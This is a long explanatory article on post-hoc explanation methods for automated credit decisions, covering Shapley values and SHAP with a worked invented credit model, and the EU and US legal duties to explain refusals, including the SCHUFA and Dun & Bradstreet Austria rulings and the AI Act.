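# Post-hoc explanation methods for automated decisions and their use in regulatory compliance

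## What a post-hoc explanation of an automated decision is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, produced after the model has been trained and without changing it. Automated decisions here are decisions about people that such a model makes or largely determines, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an employer invites a candidate to an interview. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to follow, and post-hoc methods are meant to give applicants, bank staff and regulators some account of them. Several laws require organisations to explain such decisions, so these methods are now used for compliance as well as studied in research.

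The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is fairly recent and usually credited to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. But Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the problem is much older. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, and by the 1990s researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks.

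### From features to a decision

A model's inputs, called features, are facts about a person, such as income or the number of missed payments. Its parameters are numbers that determine how the features combine. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs closely match the known outcomes of past cases, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. The model then computes a score for each new applicant. The lender chooses a threshold, approves applicants whose scores reach it and refuses the rest.

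The credit model below is invented, and so is the applicant. The debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on repaying debts.

Score = 20 + income (thousands of euros) − 0.5 × debt ratio (per cent) − 10 × missed payments, minus a further 10 if there is at least one missed payment and the debt ratio exceeds 40.

Approval needs a score of 40. The applicant earns 38,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 50 per cent and has missed one payment.

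| Part of the formula | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +20 |
| Income | 38 | +38 |
| Debt ratio | 50 | −25 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 |
| Missed payment with a debt ratio above 40 | yes | −10 |
| Score | | 13 |

The score is 27 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

Most of this is simple addition, but the extra penalty is harder to attribute. A first missed payment lowers the score by ten points for someone with a debt ratio of 30 and by twenty points for someone with a debt ratio of 50, so it has no single effect on the score in this model. The last ten points that the applicant lost result from the missed payment and the debt ratio together, and any method that assigns points to individual features has to allocate those ten somehow.

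Anyone who can see the formula can check an explanation of the refusal against what the model computes. Real applicants rarely see the formula, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that European courts have generally not required companies to disclose enough for people to recalculate their own scores.

Real systems also have more than a single threshold between the score and the decision. Martens and colleagues note that a system may combine several models and add business rules or blacklists. A bank might refuse everyone whose account is below a certain age, whatever their score, and then even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the refusal. The lender also chooses the threshold, and at a threshold of 10 the same applicant, with the same score, would have received the loan.

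A person is often involved in the process too. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), summarising a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The definition of an automated decision therefore includes "largely determines" to cover cases such as a loan officer who nearly always follows the score and so has little effect on who gets a loan.

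### Why large models are hard to read, even for their makers

The invented model contains about half a dozen numbers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Credit models are far smaller than GPT-3, but they can still be too complex for a person to follow. Martens and colleagues count random forests and XGBoost among the black boxes, and both are common choices for tables of customer data. Each combines many decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A person can read one tree, but nobody can read several hundred and say how they jointly determine a given applicant's result.

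The engineers who built such a model can see every number in it and recompute any output exactly, but they lack a much shorter description of how the numbers together produce the outputs. One cause is interaction between features, like the kind the extra penalty introduces. Three features form three pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of non-linear operations, can use any of these combinations.

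Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, add that deep networks often have more parameters than training data points. Many different parameter settings can then fit the same past cases, so a single parameter may not mean anything by itself. They also cite an estimate that people can hold only about seven rules in mind at a time. If that is even roughly right, most models in commercial use are far too complex for a person to hold in mind.

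A model's opacity also depends on the reader. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases: developers who cannot follow the computation, subject experts who find no scientific idea behind it, and lay people to whom it makes no intuitive sense. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for credit scoring, is clear to a statistician but incomprehensible to most borrowers.

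A more ordinary obstacle for firms that buy their models is that only the supplier has the details. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. Third parties provided 53% of the systems that the firms considered most important. These figures are a rough guide to credit scoring at best, because they come from about 100 firms reporting on themselves and cover all types of AI. In the 2024 edition, 34% of firms claimed complete understanding of the AI they used and 46% claimed partial understanding. The two editions' figures describe different sets of systems, so the gap between them is not evidence of a decline.

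### Interpretable models, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree for loans, in which staff can trace each step from income, employment history, credit history and loan amount to the result. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the tree be small enough to comprehend, which rules out a tree with ten thousand branches. Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough. Some critics want the law to require interpretable models.

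*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a post-hoc method as a search for a second function, used when nobody can follow the model itself. The model computes one function of the features, and the method looks for another that people can read and that approximates the model's behaviour. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the method works from a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Methods that need only this record, or the ability to submit new inputs, work on any model and are called model-agnostic. Others are model-specific and depend on the internals of one class of model.

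Some post-hoc methods describe the model exactly instead of approximating it. An example is the statement that the lender would have approved the applicant at an income of 65,000 euros. With 65 in place of 38, the formula gives exactly 40, so the statement is true of the model. However, it covers only one change to one person's file.

An explanation can be correct in what it covers and silent about the rest, and Fresz and colleagues list correctness and completeness as separate properties. Afroogh and colleagues build into their definitions an argument that treats an incomplete explanation as an incorrect one. They reason that if an explanation matched a black box completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. They conclude that any explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful, or at best of unknown faithfulness, where faithfulness is how accurately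 the explanation reflects what the model computes. They are right that faithfulness can be unknown, because an applicant who cannot inspect the model has no obvious way to tell a correct partial explanation from a wrong one.

*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) notes that post-hoc methods also work on interpretable models. The invented credit model is interpretable, so it doesn't show why anyone needs these methods, but it is useful for checking whether their explanations are correct.

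A local explanation concerns one decision, such as "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 25 points." A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "Every thousand euros of income adds a point." Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care mostly about global explanations, and individual customers about local ones. Mixing them up causes confusion, because the factor that matters most across all applicants may not be the one that decided a given case. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but one applicant was refused because of their credit history. The same can happen in the invented model. An applicant with an income of 38, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments scores 43 and gets the loan. With one missed payment, the same applicant scores 33 and is refused, and the general importance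 of income would not explain why.

The terminology is inconsistent. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it got there, and they acknowledge that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two terms.

### Four techniques, one of which explains nothing

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. Model distillation trains a simple model, the surrogate, to imitate a complex one, so that people can read the surrogate instead. A counterfactual explanation describes changed inputs for which the model would have produced a different decision, such as the income of 65,000 euros above. Federated learning trains one model across several data holders, called clients, without pooling their raw data.

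Federated learning is often listed with the other three, but it is a method for training models, not explaining them. If five banks had used it to train the invented credit model together, the formula would be no easier or harder to read than if one bank had trained it alone.

### Three questions behind "why was I refused?"

A refused loan applicant who asks why may want to know what the model computed, why people with similar files fail to repay (if they do), or whether the lender was right to refuse. Post-hoc methods address the first question, and most problems arise when someone treats their output as an answer to one of the others.

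Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining the model and explaining the world with two questions an applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The table above is a complete answer to the first question, but it doesn't explain why a missed payment should go with later default. Perhaps the borrower's budget is overstretched, or perhaps losing a job leads people both to miss payments and to default. The formula would be the same in either case, and a lender can make money using a feature that merely accompanies the cause.

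Better models and better explanations do not close this gap. Oh and Jin (2026) argue this for scientific research in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, and the argument also applies to credit. In their account, the explanation approximates the model, and the model approximates the world. The model is tested against what happened, and the explanation is tested against the model. Neither test checks how the world produces its outcomes, so a model could pass perfectly, with a perfectly faithful explanation, and still reach its predictions through a process quite unlike the real one.

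Oh and Jin accept that a reliable track record is reason enough to believe a model's predictions, but not to believe claims about the mechanism. A lender may reasonably treat a score of 13 as a sign of high risk without knowing the mechanism. An explanation can at most suggest a hypothesis about the mechanism, and only with support from outside the model, such as existing theory or an experiment.

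Afroogh and colleagues give an example of how a reader can draw a false conclusion from a faithful explanation. Suppose that age has no relation to default. A model may still use age to correct other features, for instance by comparing a person's savings with what is usual for their age (the savings example is added here). A faithful explanation will then rank age high because the computation depends heavily on it. A reader who concludes that older or younger people are worse borrowers will be wrong.

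*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also gives grounds for thinking the decision right and just. For the invented applicant, a justification would have to address three questions that the arithmetic does not answer: whether the missed payment really happened, whether 40 is a reasonable threshold, and whether it is fair to penalize the same missed payment twice.

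Górski thinks that consumers need justification, and supports this with a comparison to courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply report the score.

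The comparison is persuasive about what a refusal letter should contain, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the computation. A bank could write a sensible justification for refusing someone with high debts when the model had refused on other grounds, and only an account of the computation would expose the mismatch. Górski's own discussion includes a case where the technical explanation is useful, because an applicant who learns that the model counted age against them can use that in a legal dispute. Whether the lender was allowed to count age depends on the law, not the model.

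## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

An EU lender that refuses the hypothetical applicant may owe them an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. In the United States, the main source of this duty is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duties differ in who must explain, whether they must explain the system or the individual refusal, and whether the applicant has to ask. Several of the effective dates also changed in 2026.

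### The GDPR, and the argument over what it promised

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Both require the controller to disclose, without being asked, that it uses automated decision-making, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Under Article 13 the controller must do this when it collects the data, normally before it makes any decision.

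Article 15(1)(h) repeats the same words, but the person has to ask for the information. They can ask at any time, including after a refusal, and the controller normally has a month to answer.

All three articles refer to Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation of the decision, which is listed among the safeguards only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create rights by themselves.

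This drafting started a long dispute. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in 2017, pointing out that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also argued that a notice under Article 13 can only describe how the system works in general, because it comes before the decision, and that Article 15 should require the same general description because it uses the same words.

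Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and useful for exercising their rights. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know something about that refusal. The disagreement was over whether the same phrase can require more after a decision than before it. The narrow reading would give the invented applicant a global explanation, such as "every thousand euros of income adds a point", and the broad reading would give a local explanation of why the score was 13.

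### When a score counts as the decision

Before that question was settled, it was unclear which decisions were based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 requires. A lender can argue that a loan officer made the decision, and the bureau that supplied the score can argue that it made no decision. If both are right, the applicant has nobody to ask for an explanation. In the UK survey described earlier, firms classed only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous, so Article 22, read literally, would cover very little.

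In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in protection, because the bank usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

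If an outside bureau had calculated the invented applicant's 13 points, and the lender almost always refused applicants with scores below 40, the bureau would have to provide the explanation. The court didn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score before it no longer counts as drawing strongly on the score.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the right to explanation in a dispute over a mobile phone contract that cost ten euros a month. A phone operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) found CK's credit standing insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged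 the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more than it had already told CK.

D&B lost in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. It had given CK a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The court found that nobody could tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, thought D&B had done enough, so CK had to sue again to have the decision enforced. That second case led to the Court of Justice's ruling of February 2025.

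The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard the second case, appointed an expert to help determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert said D&B should provide at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. The court wanted a check because the information CK received indicated very good credit standing, while the profile actually used had led to a refusal over a monthly payment of ten euros.

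The Court of Justice started with the word "meaningful", which varies in sense across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word suggests usefulness, the Romanian relevance, the Spanish importance, and the German and English words can also suggest intelligibility. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and understandable. It then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision. They cannot do that without understanding the reasons for it.

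The Court concluded from this that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. The Court used recital 71 to support its reading of Article 15, so the right does not depend on the recital being binding.

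The expert's formula would not have been enough. The Court held that a controller cannot satisfy the duty merely by communicating "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A controller also cannot use complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The ruling does not forbid disclosing a formula, and for a model as simple as the invented one, the formula and the applicant's own points might well be part of a good explanation.

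The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in the data "would have led to a different result". This suggestion has attracted a lot of attention from people who work on explanation methods. Its wording is permissive, and it does not appear in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment.

It is also unclear what counts as a different result. For the invented applicant, it might mean approval, which they would have received with an income of 65,000 euros. But the Court gives a credit profile as an example of a result, and after SCHUFA the score can itself be the decision. On that reading, the lender could also tell the applicant that the score would have been 33 instead of 13 without the missed payment, even though a score of 33 would still lead to refusal.

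CK had asked for the means to verify the explanation, but the Court granted less than the expert recommended. It did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to the materials needed to recalculate the score. The words "actually applied" still mean that the explanation has to be true, so D&B had to account for the difference between the favourable result it gave CK and the profile behind the refusal. People can also check their own data under another part of Article 15. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the standard as understanding which data the controller used and how.

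### Trade secrets go to a judge first

Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Trade secrets and other customers' personal data still count in that balance, but they cannot justify refusing all information.

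A controller that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy. Through this procedure, an authority or judge may be able to verify a formula that the applicant never sees. The procedure also takes time and requires someone who can understand what the controller hands over, for which the Vienna court needed an expert.

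### How authorities and courts have applied the right

Regulators had begun to penalise empty explanations before the Luxembourg ruling. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros over a credit card application that its algorithm had rejected. The customer, who had a good SCHUFA score and a high regular income, asked why. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but would not say what had counted against this customer. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after it automatically refused credit cards to customers with good credit standing and gave inadequate answers when they asked for reasons.

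In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same articles to a dispute between Uber and its drivers. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

In each of these cases the company had said very little about the individual decision. The cases show that a general description of a scoring system is not enough, but they give much less guidance on how detailed or accurate a serious attempt at explanation must be. This is consistent with Górski's finding that European courts have generally not required enough disclosure for people to recalculate their scores.

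### A separate right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, a more specific rule has applied to consumer loans. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), consumers have what the directive calls a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This right allows them to ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

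Because the provision uses the word "involves", a lender cannot avoid the duty by showing that a loan officer approved each refusal. This removes most of the argument about "solely" for these loans. The duty falls on the creditor, whom the applicant knows, even if a bureau did the scoring, so a lender that buys scores needs enough information from its supplier to explain them.

The directive generally covers loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages. Because it is a directive, borrowers depend on the national laws that implement it, which can differ in their details.

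### The AI Act: mostly duties between companies

The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud (Annex III, amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Most of the required explanation takes place before any applicant is involved.

Article 11 requires the provider, the body that supplies the system, to write technical documentation for authorities and the bodies that certify systems before putting the system on the market. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

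Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the body that uses it, to interpret its output. The instructions must describe accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not expressly require every system to include an explanation tool.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. It also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

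Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human was involved in the decision. In a manual for businesses, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says such an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

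Simona Demkova of Leiden University considers the Article 86 right nearly ineffective in *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* (MediaLaws), written before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Demkova objects that it binds the deployer, who often doesn't know how the system works, rather than the provider, who does. In Demkova's example, a border officer using ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that a search led to a refusal and that someone checked the output manually, but this would tell the traveller nothing useful for a defence. Demkova wants courts to read Article 86 as requiring deployers to consult providers.

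The objection is good, and the supplier figures in the previous section make it more worrying. Article 13 addresses part of it, since providers will have to give deployers information about interpreting outputs, but that duty does not apply yet.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For an ordinary consumer loan, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive now provide much of this right. Article 86 may matter more for jobs, education and mortgages, where a person makes the final decision with the help of a score.

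### Was Article 86 postponed?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14.

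The amending regulation does not change or postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The right to explanation has therefore formally applied since that day.

People may be unable to use Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Under Article 111, the Regulation applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly from that date. This includes every credit model in service before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111 leaves applicants with no claim under Article 86 against a private lender until then, and none afterwards if the lender keeps its old model without significant design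 changes. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

The literal reading looks stronger because Article 111 refers to the Regulation as a whole. An applicant could still argue that the legislators kept Article 86's original application date and cannot have meant to create a right that nobody can exercise. Until a court decides, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive are much safer grounds for requesting an explanation.

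### The GDPR itself may change

The same November 2025 package included amendments to the GDPR, which the legislators are handling separately. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It also proposed letting controllers refuse abusive access requests, which people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The second change could affect applicants who use Article 15 to prepare a lawsuit.

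The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which is not yet law. In its article *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the security consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027. Articles 15 and 22 apply in their present form until then.

### The United States: reasons without a request

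American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This adverse action notice must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Congress wanted to make discrimination harder to hide and to help people learn what was wrong with their applications.

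The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a creditor cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score, so "your score was 13 and we require 40" cannot be the whole explanation. The official commentary adds that the reasons must reflect factors the creditor actually considered, and must include every principal reason, even one whose relevance would puzzle the applicant. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

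The American duty is otherwise modest, since a creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The invented lender could list the debt ratio and the missed payment without mentioning that the combination lowered the score by an extra ten points. The commentary also lets creditors choose how to select the principal reasons. One permitted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

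In 2022 and 2023 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. In the first, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, it said that a creditor cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the second, it warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that reason did not accurately describe the real one.

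CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among almost 70 documents that the acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew at once. Cooley's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking* (2025) describes this as a move away from nonbinding guidance. The withdrawal did not amend ECOA or Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for opaque models. Lenders no longer have an official statement of how the regulator reads the rules, and applicants probably face a regulator less inclined to enforce that reading.

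Some states have added their own rules. California's privacy regulator completed regulations in September 2025 that give consumers a right to learn the logic and outcome of automated technology used for significant decisions, with compliance due from 1 January 2027. The regulations help borrowers less because California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy statute. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how the AI system contributed to it. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and attempts to rewrite it continued, so a lender should check the current statute before relying on that date or the 2024 wording.

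| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | What it covers | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to the person | The system's logic and likely consequences | Unprompted, around the time the controller obtains the data | Advance notice |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller, including a credit bureau, to the person | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | On request, normally within a month | Giving a view and contesting the decision |
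| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor to the consumer | The creditworthiness assessment and its effect on the decision | On request, from 20 November 2026 | Human review |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider to authorities and certifiers | The system's design and general logic | Before marketing, from 2 December 2027 | Proof of compliance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | With the system, from 2 December 2027 | Appropriate use |
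| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to deployer, for its oversight staff | The system's limits and individual outputs | During use, from 2 December 2027 | Preventing harm, including by overriding outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; formally from 2 August 2026, but usable before December 2027 only on a contested reading | Access to legal remedies |
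| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditor to the applicant | Specific principal reasons for the refusal | Notice within 30 days of a completed application | Exposing discrimination and informing applicants |
| California regulations | Business to the consumer | The technology's logic and the outcome | On request, from 1 January 2027 | Understanding the decision |

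## Feature attribution, which scores each input's share in a decision

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one person among that person's inputs. A lender's software might report that income took 2 points off an applicant's score and a missed payment took off 15. Staff could then treat the largest deductions as the main reasons for a refusal. The division is easy if the model only adds and subtracts. But if it also has joint effects, such as an extra ten-point penalty when two inputs occur together, each method needs its own rule for splitting them.

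### Shapley values

The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide their joint earnings when some of them are worth more in combination than alone. He imagined the members joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gave each member the average amount their arrival added to the earnings. Feature attribution treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

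As a formula, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group, and the first is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

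Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms. The shares must add up to the total. Two features that add the same amount to every group must get equal shares, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. If a score is the sum of two other scores, a feature's share of it must be the sum of its shares of those two.

The proof applies once somebody has chosen v. The simplest choice gives absent features the values of one comparison case, called the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a person with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments, who scores 45. Combining that person's values with the applicant's in every possible way gives eight scores.

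| Features set to the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Income | 43 |
| Debt ratio | 35 |
| Missed payment | 35 |
| Income and debt ratio | 33 |
| Income and missed payment | 33 |
| Debt ratio and missed payment | 15 |
| All three | 13 |

Income takes off 2 points wherever it comes in the order, so its share is −2. The missed payment takes off 10 points if it is added before the debt ratio and 20 if it is added after, because having both triggers the extra penalty. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the missed payment's share is the average, −15. The debt ratio's share is also −15, by the same reasoning. The three shares sum to −32, the difference between 45 and 13, with the extra 10-point penalty split evenly between the missed payment and the debt ratio.

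### The baseline can change the leading reason

The second comparison is between the same applicant and somebody who earns 60, has a debt ratio of 50, has missed no payments and scores 55. The last column of the table averages the two comparisons.

| | Baseline scoring 45 | Baseline scoring 55 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | −22 | −12 |
| Debt ratio | −15 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Missed payment | −15 | −20 | −17.5 |
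| Total | −32 | −42 | −37 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every column. In the first, the debt ratio and the missed payment tie for first place, and income hardly matters. In the second, income ranks first and the debt ratio drops out. In the third, the missed payment ranks first.

All of these columns are correct. A Shapley value measures how much of the gap between the applicant and the baseline comes from a given feature, and when the baseline is a well-paid person with heavy debts, most of the gap does come from income. The zero for the debt ratio means only that the two people have the same ratio. That ratio still takes 25 points off the applicant's score in the formula and contributes to the extra penalty.

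In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report their assumptions along with the numbers. A lender's checklist should include the baseline, because an applicant who sees "income: −22" without it cannot tell what the number means. Lenders can choose the baseline fairly freely, since Regulation B permits more than one comparison group.

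### SHAP, and two meanings of "absent"

Few lenders would want to explain refusals by comparison with one hand-picked person. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which compares the applicant with a whole set of background data. It has become the most widely used attribution tool. In its original definition, v(S) is the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S:

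Conditional form: v(S) = E[ f(X) given that X matches the applicant on S ]

Here f is the model, X is a random person from the population and E means the average. Calculating this requires knowing how all the features vary together, which is hard with more than a few of them. Lundberg and Lee therefore approximated it by treating the features as independent. The software keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and fills in the others from the background data, whether or not the resulting person is plausible:

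Interventional form: v(S) = E[ f(applicant's values on S, background values elsewhere) ]

With one background person, this is the single-baseline calculation above. With several, it is the average of the single-baseline results, as in the last column of the table. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that some popular methods, including Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, define the first quantity but in practice estimate the second.

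The two forms agree if the features are independent, but features in credit files rarely are. Suppose everyone in the background data has the same debt ratio and no missed payments. Half live in the north of a city and earn 60,000 euros, and half live in the south and earn 40,000. The credit formula does not use district. An applicant who matches the southern group on every feature scores 10 points below the average. Interventional SHAP assigns −10 to income and 0 to district. Conditional SHAP assigns −5 to each, because knowing either one is enough to predict the lower score.

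The interventional form shows which inputs the model used to reach an output, while the conditional form shows which facts about the person would help someone predict that output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both on these grounds in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They illustrated the difference with health survey data on 25,535 people, training a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use.

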